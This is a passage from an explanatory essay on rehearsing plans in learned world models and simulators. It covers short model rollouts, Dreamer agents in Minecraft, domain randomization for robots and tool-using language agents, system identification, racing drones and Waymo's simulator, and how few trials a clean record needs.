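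Most plans are not like this, because the worst one-step error may be in a state that the plan never reaches, and the agent can often correct a mistake. In a small example in the paper, with three states and a horizon of 10, one model mixes the true probabilities with 30 per cent random noise. That model's worst one-step error is 0.14, so for e = 1 the safe horizon is less than four steps. Yet it correctly ranks a family of policies that differ only in how often they take the first of two actions.

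Janner and colleagues found a similar contrast between theory and practice. Under their first worst-case bound, the best choice was not to use the model at all, because the bound assumed that predictions would get much worse as the policy changed. They then measured this decline and found that models trained on more data lost less accuracy when the policy changed. When they replaced the pessimistic rate with a realistic one, the theory supported short rollouts.

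Still, a plan chosen by search may not be typical. The model alone is also not enough to calculate d, which requires the true probabilities for every state and action, including states nobody has visited.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. Janner and colleagues' agent picks a real state from its records, predicts a few steps, then starts again from another real state, rather than predicting a whole episode from the beginning. On Hopper, where an episode has 1,000 steps, the best results came from gradually lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15, though single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were reasonably accurate but produced a worse policy, and those of 500 were too inaccurate to be useful. With short rollouts, the policy's predicted and real rewards on Hopper matched closely, so it did not appear to be exploiting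 the model's errors.

This limits rehearsal to situations close to real experience. The movers could rehearse the next few seconds of carrying the sofa, but only from positions the sofa had already been in. The agent also needs a *value function*, a learned estimate of the rewards that come after the rollout ends, and this estimate can be wrong too.

*Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (Palenicek, Lutter and Peters, 2022) compared a learned model with a perfect one in the same algorithm to find out how much agents lose by keeping rollouts short. With the learned model, rollouts longer than three to five steps slowed learning in most of the five tasks, and at 30 steps the agent could not learn one of them. With the perfect model, longer rollouts helped, but the gains had levelled off by 20 steps. For these tasks, agents lose only a modest benefit by using short rollouts. They might lose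 more when the reward comes only at the end of a long plan, because they have to rely more on the value function.

A fixed rollout length is also crude, since a model may be accurate for 50 steps in one place and wrong after two in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proposes ending each rollout when it leaves the region where the model is accurate. Researchers often estimate this region with an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on different random samples of the same records. The models' predictions tend to differ more where there is less data. Janner and colleagues also pick one model at random for each step of a rollout, so that a policy cannot depend on the peculiarities of any single model.

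Ensembles take more computing power, but their main weakness is that all the models are trained on the same records. If a cause never appears in the records, every model will leave it out, and they may all give the same wrong answer.

*Pessimistic* planning goes further and penalizes a plan for entering unfamiliar states. MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) treats a transition as leading to a dead end if the model is too uncertain about it. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, MOReL has strong guarantees about how far its policy can fall short of the best one.

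Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) point out in *RENEW* that pessimism reduces exploration and generalization. This matters a great deal for first attempts, because an untried plan will usually pass through unfamiliar states. Pessimism makes the agent avoid good new plans as well as bad ones.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest repairing the model instead. A person looks at two imagined rollouts and says which is more physically realistic, and the model learns from the answer. This can catch obvious mistakes, such as an agent walking through a wall, without any new trials. But each answer carries little information, and the model needed about a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 real transitions.

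The method works better when it starts from a trained model and the person is asked mainly about states where the model is uncertain. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, against 93.2 per cent when the questions were spread evenly. In these tests, a program that knew the right answers replaced the person, so real people might do less well. They would also be less help with errors that look plausible, such as a slightly wrong value for friction.

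Another remedy is to replan often. In *model predictive control*, the agent plans several steps ahead, takes only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Errors have less time to build up because each new plan starts from a real state, but the agent must search again at every step. One widely used planner considers 512 action sequences, improves them in six rounds and looks three steps ahead, which requires 9,216 evaluations of the model for each action. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reduces this to 15 by starting with five sequences from a trained policy and adjusting each in the direction that raises its predicted reward. It also subtracts a penalty when several value estimates disagree.

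Replanning requires the agent to keep observing and acting, and it cannot undo an irreversible step. It corrects the plan during the real attempt, so it makes a first attempt more likely to succeed but does not make the rehearsal more accurate.

### What the best agents learned from

Some of the most impressive results come from the Dreamer series of agents, which learn mostly from rollouts in their own world models. Two of them attempted to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft, starting with nothing. The player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools and find the diamond underground in a randomly generated world. An experienced person takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

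*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples. Every copy the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps in the real game, or about 1,400 hours of play at Minecraft's usual 20 steps per second. Dreamer 3 therefore still learned through a great deal of real trial and error.

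*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without ever practising in the game. The researchers first trained a model to predict the next frames of video from the player's actions, then trained a policy to imitate the players. They then improved this policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts that started from moments in the recordings.

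Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 new worlds for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An agent that only imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent, even though it was built on a vision-language model trained on far more data. Practice in the world model therefore seems to have helped Dreamer 4 more than imitation alone would have.

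This is the closest of these results to replacing real trial and error, because the agent itself had made no earlier attempts. But Dreamer 4 learned from records of the players' many attempts. The researchers also supplied the sequence of intermediate goals that leads to a diamond, so the agent did not have to discover the overall plan. At a success rate of 0.7 per cent, its first attempt would almost certainly have failed, and it would need about 99 attempts to have an even chance of getting a diamond.

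Dreamer 4 also relied on several of the remedies above. Its rollouts begin from real moments, a value function estimates the rewards beyond their end, and a penalty keeps the policy close to human play. It needed these precautions because the model is good only over short periods. People playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But it keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

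The agent's discount factor of 0.997 gives a planning horizon of about 333 steps. If the safe-horizon theorem applied here, a guarantee with e = 1 would require a worst one-step error of at most nine in a million. The agent's model, in which inventory items change by themselves, is surely less accurate than that, so the agent succeeded without that guarantee.

In another experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained the model on video from all of Minecraft's regions, but gave it the players' recorded actions only for the Overworld, the ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. They tested it in the Nether, an underworld of lava, and the End, a region of yellow blocks and black towers. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 76 and 80 per cent of the improvement that came from training with recorded actions for every region. The model could therefore apply what it had learned about actions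 to regions it had seen only on video. But when the researchers also left out the Nether videos, it predicted scenes there poorly.

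## Varying what the model is unsure of

Ha and Schmidhuber made their model harder to exploit by adding randomness to all its predictions. In *domain randomization*, the designer varies only the features of the simulator they think might be wrong, and trains or tests a policy across many of the resulting versions. If the movers don't know whether a doorway is 78 or 84 centimetres wide, they can look for a route that works at every width in between.

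### The procedure

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used the method to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They began by listing 95 parameters that their simulator might have wrong, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck, the height of the table, the noise in the sensors and the delay between actions.

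They then gave each parameter a range. The puck's friction could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5, its mass from 100 to 400 grams, and the damping of each joint from a fifth of its default value to 20 times the default. The computer drew new values at the start of each four-second episode. Most stayed fixed until the episode ended, but the sensor noise and the delay changed at every step. The computer drew friction on a logarithmic scale, which puts half the draws below about 0.7. An even spread would have put half above 2.5 and made slippery pucks rare.

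Finally, a learning algorithm adjusted a single policy to do well across all the draws. If J_μ(π) is the reward that policy π can expect in a simulator with parameter values μ, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes

E[J_μ(π)], averaged over μ drawn from the chosen ranges.

Ordinary training in simulation is the special case in which every range is a single value. Training took about 100 million steps, which would have taken the robot more than six weeks of pushing at its normal speed. A cluster of 100 processor cores simulated them in eight hours.

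The policy does not receive the parameter values as input, because nobody could supply them on the real robot. It can succeed by choosing actions that work at any friction or by working out the friction from how the puck has moved so far. The second way requires some memory of earlier steps.

### From random textures to a Rubik's cube

The idea is older than deep learning. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 completely randomizing the aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomizing those that do.

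Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to vision by training a network to locate an object on a table from crude computer-generated images. The images had random colours and patterns on every surface, random lights, slightly varied camera positions, and up to ten other objects as distractions. They hypothesised that with enough variety in training, real images would look like one more variation. On real photographs the network was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. A robot using two of the best detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

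In one of their tests, leaving distracting objects out of training raised the detector's average error on a real table with other objects on it from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. With the target alone on the table, the error was 1.5 centimetres, close to the full method's 1.3, so testing only under that condition would not have revealed the problem.

Peng and colleagues reported the following results for their puck-pushing policies. All the simulated tests used randomized parameters.

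| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomization, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomization, learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The researchers had done little to calibrate the simulator, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently when given the same commands. They also tested which variations mattered. With the puck's friction fixed during training, the best policy's success on the real robot fell from 89 to 48 per cent. It fell to 29 per cent with a fixed delay between actions, and to 25 per cent without sensor noise. Someone thinking about how to push a puck would probably list friction before delays or sensor noise. The researchers needed 78 more trials on the real robot to learn which variations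 mattered, and a planner with only one attempt could not run those trials.

The best-known example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. When the researchers chose the ranges by hand, the policy failed to transfer. They had more success with *automatic domain randomization*, which widens the ranges step by step as the policy improves. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), the full test required 43 operations in a row, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one operation. The best policy succeeded 60 per cent of the time on cubes that needed 15 turns and 20 per cent of the time on cubes that needed 26, the hardest possible case.

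Those rates come from ten trials, so 20 per cent is two successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. The hand was much better at single operations than at the whole task. If each operation succeeds independently with probability 0.963, the chance of completing all 43 is 0.963^43, or about 20 per cent.

Roboticists have since adopted the method widely. Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to some of the field's most impressive results, including four-legged robots that walk over rough ground and the drones that beat human champions. Some newer versions choose the variations deliberately. In adversarial training, for example, a second agent learns to disturb the first as effectively as it can. Others fit the ranges to data from the real system. In Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe, engineers first make the simulator as accurate as they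 can, then use methods like randomization to deal with the remaining gap.

### The price of wide ranges

A wider range is more likely to include the true value, but it also makes training harder. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* that heavy randomization can destabilize training so much that the policy gets worse instead of improving. The usual remedy is a curriculum that starts with easy variations and adds harder ones, as automatic domain randomization does.

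Training also can't cover every combination of parameter values. If each of Peng and colleagues' 95 parameters had only a high and a low setting, there would be 2^95 combinations, or about 4 × 10^28, but their policy trained on roughly a million episodes. The method therefore depends on the policy behaving sensibly between the cases it has practised.

Varying the model over too wide a range can also make a plan too cautious. Suppose the caretaker is away and the movers care only about time. Carrying the sofa straight up takes 10 minutes if the doorway is at least 81 centimetres wide, but 60 if it is narrower, because the sofa jams. Taking the legs off first takes 30 minutes at any width. If the movers believe the doorway is between 82 and 84 centimetres wide, they should carry the sofa straight up. If they widen the range to between 78 and 84, with every width equally likely, carrying it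 straight up takes 35 minutes on average, so they should take the legs off. If the doorway turns out to be 83 centimetres wide, they will have spent 20 minutes more than they needed to.

This may be a reasonable tradeoff for the added protection. But some goals can't be reached cautiously, and if the range is wide enough, no plan for reaching them will work across all of it. The planner then has to narrow the range, which requires information about the real setting, or accept that the plan will fail in part of the range.

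### When reality lies outside the ranges

Suppose a plan succeeds in 95 per cent of the simulators within the ranges, and there is a 50 per cent chance that reality lies within those ranges. The planner can count on only a 47.5 per cent chance of success (0.5 × 0.95). If the plan also always worked outside the ranges, the chance would be 97.5 per cent. The rehearsal gives no evidence about where the true chance lies between those two figures.

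More practice within the ranges hardly helps. Raising the success rate there from 95 to 99 per cent would raise the assured chance of success only from 47.5 to 49.5 per cent. Widening the ranges so that the chance they contain reality rises from 50 to 80 per cent would bring it to 76 per cent. Even if the wider ranges cut the success rate within them to 85 per cent, it would still be 68 per cent. A planner can measure the success rate by running the simulator, but has to judge how likely the ranges are to contain reality.

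A figure of 50 per cent is not especially pessimistic when there are many parameters. If each of 95 ranges has a 99 per cent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^95, or about 38 per cent. A single miss is often harmless, because many parameters barely affect the plan. However, this calculation leaves out causes that nobody listed as parameters.

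The 95 per cent success rate is an average over many simulators, but the plan has to work in one real world. If that world resembles the 5 per cent of simulators in which the plan fails, the plan may fail every time.

### Adapting during the attempt

The best reply to this argument is that varied training can teach a policy to adapt, so the ranges don't need to contain reality exactly. If the movers can spend one minute measuring the doorway before they choose, for example, their average time falls from 30 minutes to 21, and they no longer lose time to unnecessary caution. Similarly, a policy with memory can push the puck, register how far it slides and adjust the next push. OpenAI explained its robot hand's success this way, arguing that endless variety in training forced the network to learn to identify and adjust to whatever physical world it was in.

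The robot experiments give this some support. Peng and colleagues found that a policy with a learned memory did better on the real robot than one without, although 28 trials against 12 is too few to be sure of the difference. When they stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which they had not simulated, the policy still succeeded 91 per cent of the time. OpenAI's robot hand could still perform most flips and turns when the researchers interfered with it in ways it had not met in training.

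These tests show that a policy can cope with a cause its designers never thought of, but not that it can cope with every such cause. The packet of crisps mainly changed how the puck slid, and the policy had practised with a fifty-fold range of friction. An unforeseen cause does little harm if its effects resemble those of something the designers did vary. By contrast, the detector trained without distracting objects had seen varied colours and lighting, but this did not prepare it for a cluttered table.

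Adapting also takes time and room for error. The real robot had about eight seconds for each attempt and could push the puck back if it overshot, so the first few pushes served as low-risk tests. A policy can't learn from a mistake that ends the attempt, such as dropping the cube. Adapting also still involves trial and error in the real world, since it consists of small errors and corrections during the first attempt.

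### Randomized tools for language agents

Researchers have begun to apply the same method to AI agents that act through software, for example by searching a database or sending a message. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these agents' failures are examples of the sim-to-real gap. Developers train and test the agents on tidy requests and tools that always work, then release them into settings where requests are messy and tools sometimes fail. In one set of results the paper cites, GPT-5's error rate in using tools rose from 13.5 per cent with requests in English to 28.5 per cent with requests in Chinese, and a Qwen model's rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese when the software required English.

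Liu and colleagues propose domain randomization as a remedy but don't test it. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests it by disturbing 199 tasks in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure of real software or on published research. The table groups the disturbances by what changed and gives the typical loss of accuracy across 21 models.

| What changed | Example | Loss in percentage points |
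|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request or of the tool descriptions | A typing error | Under 5 |
| Tools on offer | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 |
| Names and cost information | A more expensive tool with "Budget" in its name | About 40 |
| Tool's response | The first call times out | About 30 |

Larger models were not reliably more robust. In one family, performance fell more for the version with 32 billion parameters than for the version with 8 billion, both when names were misleading and when calls failed. But the models were small by current standards, except for OpenAI's o4-mini, which is an older system, so these losses may overstate the problem for the best agents.

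Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 disturbed examples. They left out failed calls to test whether practice with other disturbances would help with those too. The model was about as accurate on undisturbed tasks as one trained the same way on clean examples, and more accurate on disturbed tasks, at 46.3 per cent compared with 40.4. The loss from misleading names fell from 45 to 33 points, and the loss from failed calls, which the model had never practised, fell from 31.5 to 23.1. Practice with duplicate tools did not reduce the loss from them.

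The improvement on failed calls is the most direct evidence here that varied training carries over to a new kind of problem. It seems to come from persistence. After a failed call, the clean-trained model gave up without trying another call in 380 cases, compared with about 240 for the new model. But the number of wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460. The new model had learned to try again more often, but not necessarily to work out what had gone wrong. The test rewards this habit because a correct second call always earned full marks. Outside the test, a payment that appears to have timed out may have gone through, and trying again could pay the bill twice.

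Another test compared training on the problem the model would face with training on different ones. On tasks with misleading names, the clean-trained model scored 18.8 per cent. Training on other disturbances raised this to 23.0 per cent, while a training set of the same size that included misleading names raised it to 30.3 per cent. Training on other disturbances therefore achieved a little over a third of the gain, and the rest required anticipating misleading names and including them in training.

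### Officials and unwritten rules

Friction suits domain randomization because it is a number with a plausible range, and it stays the same whatever the robot plans to do. Few social uncertainties have both properties. Suppose the movers need a council permit to park their van. The wait for the permit is like friction. If permits usually take between 2 and 20 days, the movers can test their schedule against every delay in that range.

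The official's discretion is harder to model. The movers could assume a chance of refusal between 5 and 40 per cent, but that chance depends on the application, who else has asked for the same street and whether a van blocked a bus last month. If they search for the best plan while treating the chance as fixed, they may choose a plan that makes refusal much more likely. Simulating the official with a language model might capture some of this variation, but it introduces errors of its own.

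An unwritten rule is even harder to account for. Suppose everyone at the office knows that vans are never allowed near the school on market days. The movers' list has no parameter for this rule because they don't know it exists.

They can get around part of the problem by varying outcomes instead of causes. A plan that still works if the council refuses the permit, for whatever reason, doesn't depend on knowing the rule. The puck-pushing policy coped with the packet of crisps in the same way. This approach works as long as the possible outcomes are few and familiar. The movers can prepare for a refusal, a delay or a different parking space, but perhaps not for an official who rings the caretaker.

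The nearest established practice is *robust decision making*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed for problems of *deep uncertainty*. In these problems, the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works or how likely different futures are. Analysts run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. They look for conditions the failures share, such as low rainfall together with fast population growth, then revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for a changing climate.

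An invented example shows how a plan can be robust without an agreed forecast. A water agency has three options. It can build a reservoir now for 100 million dollars. It can do nothing, which costs nothing if the climate stays wet but 300 million if it turns dry. Or it can buy the land now and build only if the rivers fall, which costs 20 million in a wet future and 130 million in a dry one. If p is the probability of a dry future, the expected costs in millions are 100, 300p and 20 + 110p. Buying the land is cheapest whenever p is between about 11 and 73 per cent, so officials whose estimates differ within that range can still agree on the plan.

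Domain randomization, by contrast, needs a probability for every case because it trains for the best average, and the average can hide a group of cases in which the policy always fails. Analysts who use robust decision making look for those cases and describe them to the people who have to decide. They can also miss futures that nobody proposes, but they usually draw up the list of futures with people who know the system. Someone who has worked in the permit office for years could tell the movers about market days in a minute, although asking would also reveal to the office that somebody is planning something.

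## Calibrating the model with a few real-world probes

The movers can measure the doorway instead of looking for a route that works at every width it might have. Engineers do the same in *system identification*, estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. This can take far less real experience than learning a task by trial and error, because the simulator already contains the form of the laws and lacks only some of the numbers.

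The engineer starts with a simulator that has adjustable parameters, θ, and a guess at their values. They act on the real system, record the response, then run the same actions in the simulator. Next they look for the θ that minimizes the total squared error,

Σ (observed − predicted)².

If the predictions are still poor, they collect more data or change the simulator's equations, then fit it again.

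### Friction from two slides

Suppose someone wants to predict how far a block will slide across a floor. If friction doesn't depend on speed, a block launched at speed v stops after a distance d = v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². Launched at 2 m/s, the block slides 0.68 metres, which implies that μ is 0.30. Launched at 3 m/s, it slides 1.64 metres, which implies 0.28. The value of μ that minimises the total squared error in distance is 0.283. With that value, the formula gives slides of 0.72 and 1.62 metres for the two launches, and 2.88 metres for an untested launch at 4 m/s.

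One adjustable number can always match one measurement, so only the second slide tests the formula. The remaining errors are a few centimetres, which could easily come from the tape measure. If the second slide had been 2.3 metres long, it would have implied a μ of 0.20, and no single value would have fitted both slides well. The engineer should then suspect a missing cause, such as friction that falls with speed.

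The form of a simulator's equations matters as much as how well they are fitted to real data. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) calibrated a simulator of the Go2, a four-legged robot, in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*. Simulators usually assume that a motor delivers the force the policy commands, but real motors deliver less than commanded when the demand is high. An equation in which the force from each type of motor levels off gradually reduced the robot's error in a forward jump by 45 per cent. A cruder equation, which multiplied every command by a constant, made the error 30 per cent larger than it was with no correction.

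### When different parameters fit the same data

Repeating the slides will never reveal the block's mass, because a heavier block meets more friction but is also harder to stop, and the two effects cancel. Engineers call a parameter *identifiable* from some data if different values of it would have produced different data. Of the two parameters, only the friction coefficient is identifiable from the slides.

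To learn the mass, the engineer can push the block with a known force F and measure its acceleration, which is F/m − μg. Suppose they haven't done the slides, and a push of 10 newtons produces an acceleration of about 2 m/s². The block could have a mass of 2 kilograms and a μ of 0.30, or a mass of 2.5 kilograms and a μ of 0.20. Repeating the same push doesn't help, because both pairs predict about the same acceleration. A push of 20 newtons would distinguish them, because the first pair predicts about 7 m/s² and the second about 6.

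Sobanbabu and colleagues ran into this problem after attaching a 4.7-kilogram load to their robot. In the fitted simulator, the robot's mass rose by only 2.44 kilograms, and its body became much harder to tilt than the load could explain. The researchers suspect that the robot hadn't rolled and pitched enough during the tests to separate the effects of these parameters. Even so, the fitted simulator predicted the robot's position with a third less error than the uncalibrated one, and policies trained in it worked better on the real robot.

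The wrong values compensated for each other in the motions the researchers tested, but they would not do so for every purpose. For example, someone who used the fitted mass to decide whether a shelf could hold the robot would be off by more than 2 kilograms.

### Choosing an informative probe

Some probes narrow the possibilities much more than others. Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*, which is large when a small change in a parameter would visibly change the data. In the example of the block, a small change in μ alters the sliding distance by an amount proportional to v². If the error in measuring distance has variance σ², the information from one slide is

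I = (rate of change of d with μ)² / σ²,

which is proportional to v⁴. A slide at 3 m/s therefore provides as much information as 81 slides at 1 m/s. No unbiased estimate of μ can have a variance below 1/I, so careful analysis of a bad probe can't make up the difference.

The best probe often depends on the parameters the engineer is trying to find. In *ASID*, Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) get around this by training a robot arm to probe well on average across many versions of the simulator. This can work because probing usually takes less precision than the task. Hitting a ball to a particular spot requires knowing its mass, but almost any contact with the ball will reveal the mass. The arm carries out its probe, usually once, and the researchers fit the simulator to the result. They then train a policy for the task in the fitted simulator and try it on the real arm.

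In one test, the arm had to balance a rod on a ledge without knowing how the rod's weight was distributed. It succeeded in 6 of 9 attempts, while a policy that relied on domain randomization and made no probe failed all 9. The rod was hardest to balance when its weight was near the middle, where different distributions were difficult to tell apart, and the arm succeeded in only 1 of 3 such attempts. In a version of shuffleboard, where the arm slides a puck into a target zone, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the policy without a probe.

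Those tests compare probing with not probing, but the choice of probe also matters. In a simulated golf task, the policy hit the target 28 per cent of the time after a chosen probe and 11 per cent after random movements. Most random movements probably never touch the ball, so they provide no information about it.

Sobanbabu and colleagues' robot first performed movements the researchers had designed by hand. An algorithm then chose a second set of commands to maximize the Fisher information. The table gives the error on the real robot, where 1 is the error of a policy from the uncalibrated simulator.

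| Task | Wider randomization, no calibration | Hand-designed probes | Chosen probes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forward | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Follow speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Follow tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Some of the improvement in the last column could have come from having more data. To check this for the forward jump, the researchers replaced the chosen commands with random ones. The chosen commands gave the smaller error, 3.6 centimetres.

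The chosen commands also made the robot move faster and more often spring off all four legs at once, and the algorithm needed a penalty to avoid commands that would make the robot fall. An informative probe may therefore be riskier than an ordinary action and easier to notice.

### Measuring compared with randomizing

A planner with few real trials has to decide how much to rely on measuring the real system and how much on a policy that works despite uncertainty about it. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this trade-off on a motor-controlled pendulum. The "real" pendulum was a second simulator with a mass of 2 and a length of 1.5, which they hid from the training process. The initial guess was 1 for both.

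They varied the number of real trials used for measurement from 0 to 50, and the width of the randomization around the resulting estimate from zero to 50 per cent either way. They ran each of the 25 combinations ten times, for 250 runs in all. The trials used random forces and noisy sensor readings. The table gives the average score on the hidden pendulum with no randomization. Scores closer to zero are better.

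| Real trials | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −771 |
| 5 | about −420 |
| 10 | −344 |
| 50 | −337 |

Ten trials achieved almost all of the gain. With any real data, randomization made the result worse, and the widest setting lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. Rizvi and Tomar also trained a policy with no real data across every plausible pendulum mass and length, including the true values. It scored −749 on the actual pendulum, hardly better than the original guess.

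The figure of ten trials depends on the sensor noise. With half as much noise, about five trials were enough to reach the plateau, and with twice as much it took closer to fifty. The estimates were still poor after 50 trials, with an average distance from the true values of 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess, so the policy needed only a rough correction.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to measurement. The simulator had exactly the right equations and only two unknown numbers, whereas a real robot has friction, delays and loose joints that the equations may omit. Rizvi and Tomar say that randomization may be more useful in that case. They also don't report testing a policy with memory, the kind that did best on the real robot in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Rizvi and Tomar sensibly conclude that engineers should measure what they can and randomize over what remains,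 but their study can't show how much will remain.

### How much real flying the racing drones needed

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used about 50 seconds of real flight to correct the simulator in which they trained their racing drone, Swift. They first trained its policy for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They then flew it on the real track for three full runs while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. From these records they fitted two corrections to the simulator, one for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and one for forces the simulator modeled incorrectly. After another 20 million simulated steps with the corrections, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in 2022.

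The 50 seconds of data were only for the final correction. Kaufmann and colleagues had already fitted the simulator's model of air resistance and lift to motion-capture data from the same track, and its motor model to logs from the real drone. They also recorded 483 laps by Swift during the week of practice and racing. The human pilots had a week to practise on the track too, so the contest was reasonably fair, but the races were far from Swift's first attempt at the course.

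Simulation did badly without real data, but only a little was needed. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three other methods, including one that used domain randomization, in a simulator with realistic flight forces or realistic position errors, and none completed a lap. A second round of real flights changed Swift's lap time by only about 0.02 seconds. More flights of the same kind would not have revealed that Swift couldn't detect its opponent, and four of its ten losses were collisions with the other drone.

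*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a later drone that won without motion capture. The organizers of an April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi banned motion capture and did not let teams measure the track precisely. The researchers varied most of the simulator's parameters by 40 per cent or more during training, and their drone beat three human champions in a knockout tournament.

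The team still had to calibrate it on site because the camera sat on a flexible mount that shifted after crashes and repairs. Each time, the team flew the course with one of its safer policies, then adjusted the camera's assumed angle until the predicted outlines of the gates matched the recorded images. An ordinary flight was enough for this because the team knew the size and shape of the gates.

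The simulator predicted the drone's average times closely, but not how often it would crash. Many policies completed about 90 per cent of their simulated flights, yet the one that won the time trial completed 5 of 7 real ones. The simulator left out errors in the vision system, and these errors caused some of the real crashes. The winning policy's two crashes happened when violent turns overloaded a motion sensor. A simulator that accurately predicts how fast a plan will go can therefore still misjudge how likely it is to fail.

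### Waymo's simulator

Unlike a drone track, which holds only gates and perhaps another drone, a street is full of people. As Understanding AI points out, a full simulation of a police officer directing traffic would have to include his brain as well as his body. Waymo has approached this problem with huge amounts of recorded real traffic. Its fleet had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the current rate at 50 million miles a quarter, so the fleet now takes about five weeks to match the 20 million real miles that Waymo reported in 2021.

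In February 2026 Waymo announced a new simulator, the Waymo World Model. According to Response.jp's *Waymo、グーグル・ディープマインドと共同開発の自動運転シミュレーション発表* (2026), earlier simulators in the industry learned only from recorded driving. The new one builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large, varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the camera images and laser distance readings that its cars would receive. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road or describe a scene in words, and they have used it to simulate a tornado and an elephant in the street. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. Long simulations are still hard to keep stable.

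General video reduces the need for driving data about rare events, such as meeting an elephant. But because these events are rare, Waymo has few real encounters against which to check the simulated ones. That may not matter if the car only has to stop for any large animal, but it would matter more if the right action depended on what the elephant did next.

Waymo drives mainly to sell rides, and it provided more than 1.5 million in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Most of the miles driven probably repeat situations Waymo has recorded many times, so they may add little to its simulator. Still, that simulator, one of the most advanced in use, has developed alongside a rapidly growing supply of real driving experience.

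### What a clean record shows

Three flights were enough to correct Swift's simulator because each one produced hundreds of measurements. But each flight gives only one result, success or failure, for testing whether the drone will finish, so a few successes are very weak evidence that it will.

If a plan fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

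p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

When more than about 20 trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials. After Bahnam and colleagues corrected for the overloaded sensor, the policy completed all three of its remaining flights, which they describe as a success rate of 100 per cent. Three flights are too few to rule out a failure rate of 60 per cent. With ten trials, one failure would raise the limit from 26 to 39 per cent.

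These limits are based only on the count of successes. If a simulator predicted the drone's path to within a few centimetres on all ten flights, the planner could reasonably be more confident than the table suggests. But that extra confidence is justified only if the simulator includes whatever might cause a failure, and Bahnam and colleagues' simulator got the times right without including it. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the real attempt and that one trial doesn't affect the next.

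### Probing an institution

Even a physical probe can alter what it measures. In Memmel and colleagues' shuffleboard game, each shot pushed some of the wax aside, which slightly changed the friction for the next shot. Probing an institution can change it much more, because the people in it may notice the probe and guess its purpose.

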